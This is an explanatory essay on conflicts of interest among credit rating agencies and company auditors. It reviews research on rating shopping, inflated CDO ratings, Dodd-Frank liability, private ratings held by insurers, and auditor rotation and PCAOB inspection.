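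Reputation gives a rating agency a reason to be honest, because it can't sell ratings that nobody trusts. But agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or twenty years before repayment is due. A generous rating brings in a fee this year, and the evidence that it was too generous may not appear until long after the analyst has left.

### Shopping and catering

Rating shopping means asking several agencies for a preliminary view and publishing only the most favourable. It inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies assess the same bond, and each is equally likely to be one step too low, exactly right or one step too high, so each is correct on average. Suppose also that their errors are independent. The seller publishes the highest of the three ratings, which will usually be too high.

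| Agencies consulted | Chance the published rating is too high | Average inflation (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.67 |

With three agencies, the published rating avoids being too high only if none of them errs upward, which happens 8 times in 27.

An agency caters when it raises its ratings to win business. If one of the three agencies adds a step to every rating, it wins about 65% of the deals instead of 33%, assuming the seller splits ties evenly. Average inflation rises to about 1.2 steps. If its rivals then do the same, each agency is back to a third of the market, and published ratings are 1.67 steps too high on average. An agency that alone returned to honest ratings would lose most of its clients.

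Shopping for a favorable rating is harder with ordinary corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn note that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the US, whether or not the company pays, so a company cannot hide a low rating by refusing to pay for it. Sellers of more complex products can hide one this way, because an agency cannot rate those products without private information from the seller.

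### Ratings before and after S&P began charging

For four years, until July 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's until S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain this change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

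The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. It lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the agency was pleasing clients.

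*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers another explanation for the same episode. A company that pays an agency also has reason to show it private information, which could justify a higher rating. The study found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also tended to precede higher profits. Both explanations can be true, since an agency can learn more about its clients and still favour them. But this study makes it hard to treat the whole increase as bias, and it suggests that returning to investor payment might leave agencies knowing less.

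### AAA ratings beyond the agency's own model

The evidence against the agencies is stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were central to the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for them by selling its own debt in layers, called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first and the AAA tranche last. Sellers want the AAA tranche as large as possible because investors accept a lower interest rate on it.

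*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how the banks that put CDOs together could bargain with the rating agencies. The banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before asking for a rating. If a bank and an agency disagreed about the assumptions, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

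Griffin and Tang obtained one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including the share of each CDO that the agency's own model would have rated AAA. The agency rated a larger share AAA in 84% of cases, and the average difference across the sample was 12.1 percentage points. Among the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, that share was 42.6%, but the agency rated 69.4% AAA. Losses would have had to exceed about 57% of the pool to reach the AAA tranche under the model, but only about 31% to reach the AAA tranche that investors bought. For the fifth with the largest AAA share under the model, the average difference was close to zero.

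Possible good reasons to depart from the model, such as the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance and other safeguards, did not explain these adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. The agency had also relaxed its standard for default risk. In the version that Griffin and Tang published in 2012, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only the agency's AA standard. Allowing for both the adjustments and the relaxed standard, the average AAA tranche had about as much protection as a BBB one.

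The study doesn't show what the analysts were thinking. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. The SEC had examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, such as one in which an analyst said a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Still, a systematic upward adjustment that predicts later downgrades is a serious problem even if nobody wrote down a reason for it.

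Researchers disagree about whether shopping or catering did more damage. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that sellers had picked the most lenient agency. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one. They also found that an agency tended to adjust its results upward when its rival's assumptions were more lenient, which looks like catering. Requiring a second opinion may therefore not help if both agencies want the same client.

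### Did competition from Fitch make ratings worse?

Many policymakers expected competition to improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, the third large agency. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, the researchers could compare Moody's and S&P's ratings across industries and over time, controlling for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all of them.

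Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. They also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, companies with a junk rating were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

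Ratings shopping cannot easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all the bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable by reducing the profits an agency could expect from keeping it. They don't claim this happens in every market, and they cite research finding that S&P made ratings of insurance companies more informative when it entered that market, which one agency had dominated.

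Their result is also disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but allowed for unobserved industry features that might affect both Fitch's growth and ratings. They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. So it is uncertain whether Fitch's growth inflated corporate ratings, and the evidence is weaker than the evidence on CDOs. But neither study supports the idea that more agencies would improve ratings, at least while issuers choose among them.

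### Reforms that left the issuer in charge

Some US reforms tried to keep commercial interests away from the analysts. SEC rules barred the people who rate a bond from negotiating the fee for the rating, and later barred agencies from issuing a rating if sales staff had taken part in deciding it. However, Carrier Management (2013) reported that SEC examiners had found four smaller agencies failing to keep their analytical and business divisions separate. Even if the separation were complete, analysts would still know that their employer needs clients.

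SEC Rule 17g-5 was meant to let rival agencies check each other's work. When a seller hires an agency to rate a structured product, such as a CDO, it must put the information it gives that agency on a password-protected website that other registered agencies can use. A rival could then publish its own rating and expose an inflated one. Rivals seldom did, because an unsolicited rating takes as much work as a paid one, earns no fee and may annoy a future client.

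Another part of Rule 17g-5 prohibits an agency from issuing ratings for a client that supplies 10% or more of its yearly revenue. This limits how much an agency can depend on one client, but an agency with twenty equal clients may still worry about how the other nineteen will react if it rates one harshly.

The European Union tried rotation, but only for re-securitisations, products such as CDOs that pool pieces of other securitised debt. Since 2013, EU rules have limited an agency to four years of rating new re-securitisations backed by assets from the same originator. The agency then cannot take a new contract for as long as the expired one lasted, up to four years. Small agencies are exempt, and so are sellers who use at least four agencies, each with more than 10% of the rated market. The European Commission had proposed rotation for a much wider range of ratings. The market for re-securitisations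 had already shrunk after the crisis, and the EU banned most of them from 2019, so the rule has produced little evidence about whether rotation works.

### The proposal to assign raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have taken the choice of agency away from the seller. A new board with a majority of investor representatives would have assigned an agency to give each structured product its first rating. The board could have used a lottery or rotation and taken agencies' past accuracy into account. The seller would still have paid and could have bought more ratings, but it could not have avoided the first one. The agency would have had no reason to please the seller to get the job.

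House and Senate negotiators dropped the amendment. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea for two years and then create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. Franken's board was the default design, but the law set no deadline for creating the system.

The SEC's staff delivered the study in December 2012, according to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. Supporters of assignment argued that it would stop sellers from shopping for the first rating, reduce the conflict of interest and give smaller agencies a chance to compete on accuracy. Opponents replied that an agency with guaranteed work might make less effort. The board would also have to judge accuracy, which is difficult when defaults are rare and take years to appear. Investors might treat an assigned rating as government-approved and stop doing their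 own analysis. Some opponents also objected on constitutional grounds to the government's role in choosing who gives an opinion.

The staff neither recommended nor rejected the board, but suggested a public discussion of three options: Franken's system, a stronger Rule 17g-5, and other ways of paying agencies. The SEC held that discussion in May 2013 but never proposed an assignment rule. The idea failed because Congress left the decision to an agency that could postpone it indefinitely, not because a trial had shown it didn't work. Researchers tested a version of the idea in a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

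A more basic objection is that removing a reason to inflate ratings does not make agencies good at rating. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, from stories.finance, makes this argument using the period from July 2007 to June 2009, when S&P had no commercial incentive to inflate its ratings of subprime mortgage bonds. That period is an imperfect test, because S&P was reassessing bonds it had already rated, and large downgrades would have meant admitting its own mistakes. But the general point is right, so assignment would need some check on accuracy to avoid protecting careless agencies as well as honest ones.

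### Penalties and false warnings

Dodd-Frank also made it easier to sue agencies for failing to investigate properly and gave the SEC more power to penalise them. It removed an exemption that had protected agencies when issuers quoted their ratings in official sale documents. Agencies responded in July 2010 by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. This stalled sales of bonds backed by assets such as car loans, because the sale documents for those bonds had to include ratings. The SEC soon agreed not to enforce that requirement, which left agencies facing a weaker threat of liability than Congress had intended.

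In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014) examined corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012. Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015) gives their main figures. After the Act, agencies gave bonds a junk rating 20% more often and issued false warnings, meaning junk ratings for companies that do not default within a year, nearly twice as often. Downgrades also became less informative, in that stock and bond prices reacted less to them.

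Dimitrov and colleagues explain this with a model by the economist Stephen Morris. In the model, an adviser who fears seeming biased toward one answer starts giving the opposite answer even when the evidence doesn't support it, so the listener learns less. The pattern was stronger where Fitch had a small share of the market, which fits the idea that Moody's and S&P were protecting valuable reputations.

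A simple calculation shows how penalties alone can produce the same result. Let q be the chance that a company will default, F the penalty for having rated it too high if it does, and L the cost of giving a low rating to a company that turns out to be sound, such as an angry client. The agency does better with a low rating when

q × F > (1 − q) × L

If F is nine times L, the agency gives a low rating to any company with more than a 10% chance of default. If F rises to nineteen times L, the cutoff falls to 5%. A company with a 6% chance of default then gets a low rating, although 94 out of 100 such companies will not default. The agency has learned nothing new about these companies, but it is now more willing to underrate a sound company to avoid overrating one that defaults.

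The study has stronger evidence that ratings became harsher than that fear of penalties was the cause. The Act covered all the agencies at once, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison, and the period includes a financial crisis that might have made analysts more cautious anyway. The definition of a false warning is also crude, because most companies that deserve a junk rating survive any given year. The weaker price reactions are better evidence that fear was the cause, since investors should have learned more from harsher ratings if they were based on better analysis. The study covers corporate bonds, where inflated ratings had been a smaller problem than in CDOs.

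Excess caution can also do harm. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) used a difference-in-differences design and found that low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar unrated companies. If the insurer's clinician were penalized only for wrongful approvals, she could likewise start overriding correct recommendations. A fair scheme would also have to count unjustified overrides as errors.

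The Act did not make agencies cautious everywhere. The economists Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker studied bonds backed by mortgages on commercial property, such as offices and shopping centres. In July 2011 S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion deal shortly before it was due to close, because of a problem with S&P's method. Issuers then stopped hiring S&P for a large part of that market. Most of these bonds have ratings from several agencies, so Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's ratings with its rivals' on the same deals. They found that S&P's ratings became more generous than its rivals' and that it recovered some of the lost business.

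The two findings are compatible because S&P rated almost every corporate bond regardless of who paid, so a harsh rating lost it little business, while issuers in the commercial mortgage market could choose not to hire it. This evidence covers only one agency after one unusual mistake, but it suggests that when an agency is short of work, the threat of penalties does not outweigh the pressure to be chosen by clients.

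### Private ratings held by insurers

The same conflict has since appeared in private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to a restricted group, so the public cannot compare them with other opinions. Life insurers increasingly lend to companies through private deals and rely on these ratings. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) explains that they have become critical for calculating how much capital an insurer must hold.

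Having the investor pay does not remove the conflict of interest here. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) describes these ratings as visible only to the investor who pays for them. An insurer that wants to hold less capital has reason to prefer a generous rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that participants' ratings leaned toward what suited their investor clients, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Having investors pay worked better when they mainly wanted to know the risk.

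Private ratings covered $46 billion of insurers' bonds in 2018 and $481 billion in 2025, or 12.2% of their bond portfolios. Columbia Business School's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) summarises the study behind these figures, by Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, yet agencies downgraded them less often. According to Institutional Investor, the researchers estimated that insurers would need over $4 billion more capital if these bonds carried the same capital charges as comparable public ones.

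Two other studies connect the growth to capital rules. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found that insurers short of capital moved toward privately rated bonds after a reform of those rules. The private ratings were inflated even among bonds from the same issuer, so differences between issuers cannot fully explain the inflation. Drexler and Polacek, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that the insurers most affected by a proposed reform sharply increased their use of private ratings. Their method distinguishes the extra interest private bonds pay because they are hard to sell from the extra interest they pay for default risk.

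The agencies' own contributions to this debate deserve more suspicion, since they have money at stake. KBRA, a smaller agency, answered the Columbia study within days in *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing* (2026). Fitch had earlier accused smaller agencies of inflating private ratings. Its data came from a report that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators, had published and then retracted. KBRA accused Fitch of making the claim to win business in the same market. The retracted report cannot settle their dispute.

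The SEC staff's annual report of January 2025 described rating agencies' expansion into private credit, and the latest edition came out in April 2026. In March 2026 the SEC enforced the 10% limit against Egan-Jones, a small agency active in private ratings, and refused it a temporary exemption (SEC, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that the agency wanted the exemption after a client requested an unusually large number of ratings in November 2025. Also in March, the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones had the resources to produce ratings "with integrity". The agency had applied to regain the right, lost in 2013, to rate government debt and asset-backed bonds, and the SEC rejected the application in August.

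State insurance regulators have chosen to check ratings rather than change who buys them. In August 2024 the NAIC gave its own valuation office the power to challenge any rating the office does not consider a reasonable measure of risk. This resembles a back-check, except that the office would pick bonds that look suspicious rather than a random sample. The power was due to begin in January 2026, but KBRA (2026) reported in June that the NAIC had delayed it. In August the NAIC was still revising its plan for vetting the agencies. Rodriguez (2026), in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, reported further checks on ratings and valuations in September. Meanwhile, insurers can still choose the agencies whose ratings determine how much capital they need.

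## Company auditors and compulsory rotation

Rotation has been tried much more fully among company auditors than among credit rating agencies, where the EU's rule covered a market that was already shrinking. An auditor examines a company's annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain a material misstatement, an error large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. Investors want that opinion because the company's managers prepare the accounts and often gain from flattering ones. But the company pays the auditor and can replace one who objects too often.

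### Why an auditor may give way

Formally, a committee of the company's directors chooses the auditor in the US, and shareholders vote on the board's candidate in the EU. Managers may still control the choice in practice, as de Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld (2020) point out in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, argue that auditors are tempted to give way because of the profits they expect from keeping a client.

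Those profits tend to come late, because a new auditor has to learn the business and may have offered a discount to win the work. For example, an audit with a yearly fee of $2 million might cost the audit firm $2.4 million in the first year and $1.7 million in each later year. The firm would lose $400,000 in the first year and earn $300,000 a year after that. If it discounts future profits at 10% a year, a client it expects to keep forever is worth $3 million to it once the first year is over. A ten-year limit cuts that to about $1.7 million, and with one year left the client is worth less than $300,000.

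An auditor puts this business at risk by refusing to approve the accounts, so it is part of C, the cost of an honest refusal. Rotation lowers C, but in this example most of the reduction comes near the end of the term. Rotation also doesn't stop a company from dismissing an auditor early.

The partner who leads an audit may have more at stake than the firm does. Demetrios Logothetis chairs the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created to inspect auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he recalled reports that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, found it harder to enforce its standards as its partners gained stronger financial incentives of their own and its local offices became more independent.

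### Familiarity against knowledge

The case for rotation is that, over time, auditors come to trust a client's managers too much and repeat last year's tests. Federsel, in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, adds that managers who can predict the tests can hide a misstatement. Rotation also gives auditors a reason to be careful, because a successor will soon read their files. Researchers call this the embarrassment effect.

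Deloitte had audited SCANA, a South Carolina electricity company at the centre of a large fraud case, for about 70 years. Laura Posner, a lawyer who sued Deloitte over the audits, told Accounting Today that SCANA's executives had worked at Deloitte (*SEC Plans Changes on Audit and Accounting Requirements*, 2026). Deloitte agreed to a $34 million settlement, but this doesn't establish that the long relationship caused the audit failure.

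The case against rotation is that new auditors know less about the company. In the first year, an auditor may not know which subsidiary keeps poor records or which estimates were wrong before. Horton and colleagues cite American research in which audits failed more often early in the auditor's relationship with a company. However, most of that research covers companies that changed auditor by choice, sometimes after a quarrel or during financial trouble, so it is a poor guide to the effects of compulsory changes at healthy companies.

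A rotation rule can require a company to change its lead audit partner or its whole audit firm. When only the partner changes, a colleague takes over with much the same team, methods and files. Little knowledge is lost, but the new partner inherits the firm's habits, and the firm still wants to keep the client. When the firm changes, everyone on the audit is new and the old firm no longer earns income from it.

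### The American and European rules

The US limits partners, and the EU limits both partners and firms.

| Place | Limit for the lead partner | Limit for the audit firm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 years, then 5 years away | None |
| EU default | 7 years, then 3 years away | 10 years, then 4 years away |
| Netherlands | 5 years | 10 years, with no extension |
| Italy | 6 years from 2006, 7 from 2013 | 9 years |

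Before 2002, the American audit profession's own rules required partners to rotate after seven years. Congress shortened this to five years in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed that year after Enron (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*). The five-year limit also applies to the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work.

The EU adopted its rotation rule for audit firms in 2014, after the financial crisis, and it took effect in June 2016. It covers listed companies, banks and insurers. Member states can let a company keep its auditor for 20 years if it puts the audit out to public tender, or for 24 if it hires a second firm to audit jointly with the first. A regulator can grant two more years in exceptional cases. The European Commission had first proposed a six-year limit. Companies with very long auditor relationships had until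 2020 or 2023 to end them, so most evidence on the EU-wide rule is recent.

The PCAOB considered a similar rule for the US. The House of Representatives voted against the idea in July 2013, and the board dropped it early the next year after pushback from legislators (Tysiac, 2014, *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU*). The US never tried the rule, just as it never tried the proposal to assign credit raters.

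The American rules may soon loosen. In July 2026 Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said the agency might revisit its auditor independence rules, with a proposal in 2027 at the earliest. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the profession, reported this in *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). Those rules set some details of partner rotation, such as the five years a partner must spend away from a client. Congress set the five-year limit on a partner's service, so the SEC could not drop that limit on its own.

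### How researchers judge an audit

Nobody outside an audit can see how good it was, and a clean opinion on honest accounts looks the same whether or not the auditor worked hard. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs, each with a weakness.

| Measure | What a better audit should bring | Why researchers dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Fewer unexplained movements in the accounts | A company can have good business reasons for them |
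| Restatements, or corrections to published accounts | Fewer in the long run | A new auditor who finds an old error also causes one |
| Share-price response to profits | A closer link between the two | It shows what investors believe, not what the auditor did |
| Key audit matters, the main risks an auditor reports | New topics after a change of auditor | A different list need not be a better one |
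| Inspection findings | Fewer serious faults | They depend on which files inspectors choose and how strict they are |

Abnormal accruals, the most common of these measures, need some explanation. Accruals are the parts of reported profit that have not yet turned into cash, such as a sale whose customer hasn't paid. Managers can inflate profit by being optimistic about them. One version of the measure looks at working capital, roughly what a company expects to collect or use up within a year minus what it owes, leaving out cash and short-term debt. It assumes that working capital should grow in line with sales:

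abnormal accruals = | WC − previous WC × (sales ÷ previous sales) |

A company with $100 million in assets had $20 million in working capital last year. If its sales grew by 10%, its expected working capital this year is $22 million. If it reports $27 million, the unexplained $5 million is 5% of its assets. The company may have inflated its profit, or it may have won a large customer who pays slowly. The measure also uses the absolute value of the difference, so an overcautious figure of $17 million would count just as heavily against the auditor.

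### Partner changes and firm changes

Italy is a good place to compare the two kinds of rotation because it has required listed companies to change audit firm since 1975 and has also limited partners' terms since 2006. Horton and colleagues studied 227 Italian companies between 2006 and 2012, with 74 compulsory changes of partner within the same firm and 76 compulsory changes of firm. Since a new firm always brings a new partner, they first estimated the effect of a new partner and then tested whether a new firm had any further effect.

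In years with a new audit partner, abnormal working capital was lower by 36% of its average. Two other measures of unexplained accounting, one based on profits and cash flows and the other on unpaid sales, were lower by 26%. Changing the audit firm as well brought no further improvement on any measure, and it significantly offset part of the new partner's effect on working capital. Comparing each company only with its own previous year gave similar results for new partners, with drops of 27% to 33%.

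The effect at a typical company was probably smaller than 36%. That figure equals about 3.6% of a company's assets, but all abnormal working capital at the median company came to only 4.2% of assets. A minority of companies with extreme figures may therefore account for much of the effect.

Investors' reactions were less consistent. Share prices followed reported profits more closely in years with a new partner, but a change of firm offset this effect. The pattern disappeared when the researchers compared only the year of the change with the year before.

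Horton and colleagues warn against concluding that partner rotation is enough, because every Italian partner in the study also knew that a rival firm would eventually take over the files. A partner who expects only colleagues to see the work may be less careful, and a colleague who finds a mistake may keep quiet to avoid embarrassing the firm. The Italian data can't show whether partner rotation would work alone, since Italy never had it without firm rotation. The researchers also looked at 1993 to 2004, when Italy rotated only firms, and found no clear benefit from a new firm then either.

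The US requires audit firms to rotate lead partners but does not require companies to change audit firms, and Gipper and colleagues found little benefit from this partner rotation. They used confidential PCAOB records to follow over 3,300 companies from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of lead partner. They assessed audit quality using accruals, restatements, warnings about internal controls and inspection findings. On average, quality did not decline over a partner's five years or improve when a new partner arrived. The only exception was that companies announced more restatements in a new partner's first two years, which could mean that new partners were finding old errors.

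The study had enough data to detect a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% of assets. Partner rotation could still be useful, because five years may be short enough to prevent the decline that the rule targets, and the researchers had no American companies without the rule for comparison. They also found that new partners worked more hours for lower fees, then gradually fewer hours for higher ones. The extra work may have made up for what the new partners didn't know.

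Federsel's results favor changing the audit firm over changing only the partner. He examined key audit matters in 6,103 annual reports from companies in 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. Auditors must describe these matters in their public reports, so readers can see, for example, that an audit focused on the value of a factory one year and on doubtful revenue the next. New firms changed the list of matters considerably in their first year, whereas new partners barely changed it. Federsel suggests that a firm's standard methods and gradual handovers leave a new partner little room to start fresh.

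The two European studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A new firm can pick new topics and still let managers stretch the figures, just as a new partner can insist on more cautious figures while describing the same risks. The Italian study is more relevant to resistance to pressure, because accruals come closer to what managers and auditors argue about, but neither study's measure shows whether an auditor gave way.

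### Partners who will soon leave

Mismatched limits for audit firms and partners can leave a partner with a short term. If a firm may stay nine years and a partner seven, the first partner can serve seven years, leaving two for the next. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality in Italy where the partner had the shorter term. They suggest that such a partner has less reason to learn about the client, inherits only part of the predecessor's knowledge, and faces too little monitoring from a successor. According to EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon*, they judged quality from companies' financial reports, so the usual doubts about such measures apply.

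This appears to conflict with the earlier Italian finding, since a partner who takes over partway through a firm's term often has little time left. One possible explanation is that a newcomer brings a brief improvement in the first year and then invests too little in the rest of the term. The measures and periods also differ, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

The problem seems avoidable. The Dutch limits of five years for a partner and ten for a firm allow two equal terms, while the EU's default limits of seven and ten leave the second partner with three years. An audit firm under the Italian rules could also split its nine years into terms of five and four.

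### First-year mistakes and discounts

The Netherlands planned its own rotation rule for 2014 and then dropped it in favour of the EU's, but many companies had already acted. De Jong and colleagues found that 74 of 114 Dutch listed companies changed audit firm between the 2012 and 2016 financial years.

The paper's summary reports a higher probability of errors in first-year audits, but this comes from a survey of opinions, not a count of errors. Of about 170 auditors, companies, investors and regulators who answered the question, 57% agreed that mistakes were more likely in the first year and 18% disagreed. Their opinions deserve some weight because many of them had seen such audits first-hand.

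The researchers also checked annual reports for seven signs that an auditor had been strict, such as a qualified opinion or a late publication. None became significantly more or less common in the first year after a company changed auditors. The only significant result was that companies were less likely to issue a profit warning or write down the value of an asset in the outgoing firm's last year. If departing auditors feared embarrassment, they should have demanded more of these. But this is weak evidence that departing auditors relax, because it is one result out of seven and a healthy company has nothing to warn about.

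The evidence on fees is firmer. Among the 25 or so largest companies on the Amsterdam exchange, audit fees fell by an average of 9.4% when a new firm took over. Among smaller listed companies, they rose by an average of 16.3%, although the median rise was 0.9%. Audit firms apparently charged the famous companies less to win them as clients.

De Jong and colleagues worry that a firm paid a smaller fee will spend fewer hours on an audit that needs more. But Gipper and colleagues found that in the US, firms that took over a client charged much less and worked many more hours. Those firms were more likely to report weaknesses in the client's internal controls, and inspectors were also more likely to find fault with their work. This suggests that both sides of the argument about long tenure are partly right, although most of these companies chose to switch auditors and may have been unusual.

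A discount matters for independence even if the audit is thorough, because it suggests that the firm expects to earn the money back over the following years. The firm would lose that future income if it upset the client.

### Rotation and the Big Four

The EU also hoped that rotation would help smaller audit firms compete. In 2011 the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) held more than 85% of the market for auditing large and listed companies in most member states.

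*Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* compares companies under the EU rule with private companies, with the US, and with Italy, where companies had rotated audit firms for decades. It estimates that concentration fell slightly or not at all. De Jong and colleagues found the Dutch market as concentrated as before, and Grant Thornton and others left it. A company that has to replace one of the Big Four usually hires another, because few smaller firms can audit subsidiaries around the world or absorb the cost of regulation and lawsuits.

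A loss of competition may not harm independence much, since competition did not clearly make appraisers or credit rating agencies more honest. In auditing, Gipper and colleagues found that clients in competitive local markets pushed harder for lower fees when a new partner arrived.

### Inspecting audits instead

Inspection works by raising p, the chance that someone catches a bad approval, without requiring anyone to give up what they know about a client. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it must publish the results. Inspectors choose files and check whether the auditor had enough evidence to support the opinion, but they don't repeat the audit. A serious deficiency means the auditor didn't have enough evidence, even if the accounts turn out to be correct.

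Researchers have found good evidence that these inspections help. Some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, although companies based there sold shares in the US. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. The auditors it could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail, reported more weak controls and allowed less manipulation of profits. The two groups had not differed before inspections began, which makes the inspections a more likely cause than national habits. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied the system's gradual introduction and found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' profit figures once it applied.

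Inspections may also affect partners' careers. In Gipper, Hail and Leuz's study, about 38% of partner changes within firms came before the five-year limit. Early changes without an obvious reason, such as retirement or promotion, were more likely after a PCAOB finding, especially a severe one, but not after a finding by the firm's own inspectors. This is only a correlation, since a firm may remove a partner for several reasons at once, but it fits the idea that criticism from outside harms a partner's career more than criticism from colleagues.

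It is harder to say whether audits are still improving. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports the board's view that they are. The board found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits it inspected in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that the latest fall is too large to be credible. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%.

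The article suggests that a more lenient regulator may explain the fall, but acknowledges that this is speculation. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. Audit firms can also challenge a draft finding before the public sees it, and the law keeps those challenges secret. The article puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, but this treats the inspected audits as a random sample, and Logothetis describes the board's sample as non-statistical. A change in which files inspectors chose could also have lowered the rate.

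The board now plans to concentrate on firms' systems of quality control, the procedures a firm uses to supervise and check its own audits. Logothetis argues that inspectors learn too little about how a whole firm works from a limited set of files, but promises that they will keep reading individual files. Hohl thinks the new approach could be tougher on firms. But a partner can follow every procedure and still accept a client's optimistic estimate, which an inspector can find only by reading the file.

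A new standard for these systems, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026. In June, the board proposed dropping its requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved a set of amendments in November (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes into force*).

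The evidence so far supports public inspection more than rotating audit firms, and probably more than rotating partners. But a government can make inspection milder without repealing anything. A ten-year limit is harder to weaken unnoticed, because anyone can check how many years have passed.

### Laboratory evidence on who hires the auditor

Rotation and inspection both leave the company with its influence over who audits it. Laboratory experiments can remove that influence and see what changes.

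Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, had participants value a fictional company for sale. Some played auditors for the buyer and others auditors for the seller, and all worked from the same information. Those on the seller's side gave higher values. The researchers then asked for private estimates and paid for accuracy, so the participants no longer had any reason to please a client. These estimates still favored the client, which suggests that the participants believed their own biased figures.

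As with the forensic experts, the threat of being caught would probably do little to reduce a bias that people sincerely hold, which limits what inspection can achieve.

*Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) describes an experiment in which participants played managers, investors and auditors in experimental markets. Auditors compromised their independence less often when investors, rather than managers, had the power to hire and fire them. Because everything else about the market stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of who selects the auditor, which studies of real companies can't do.

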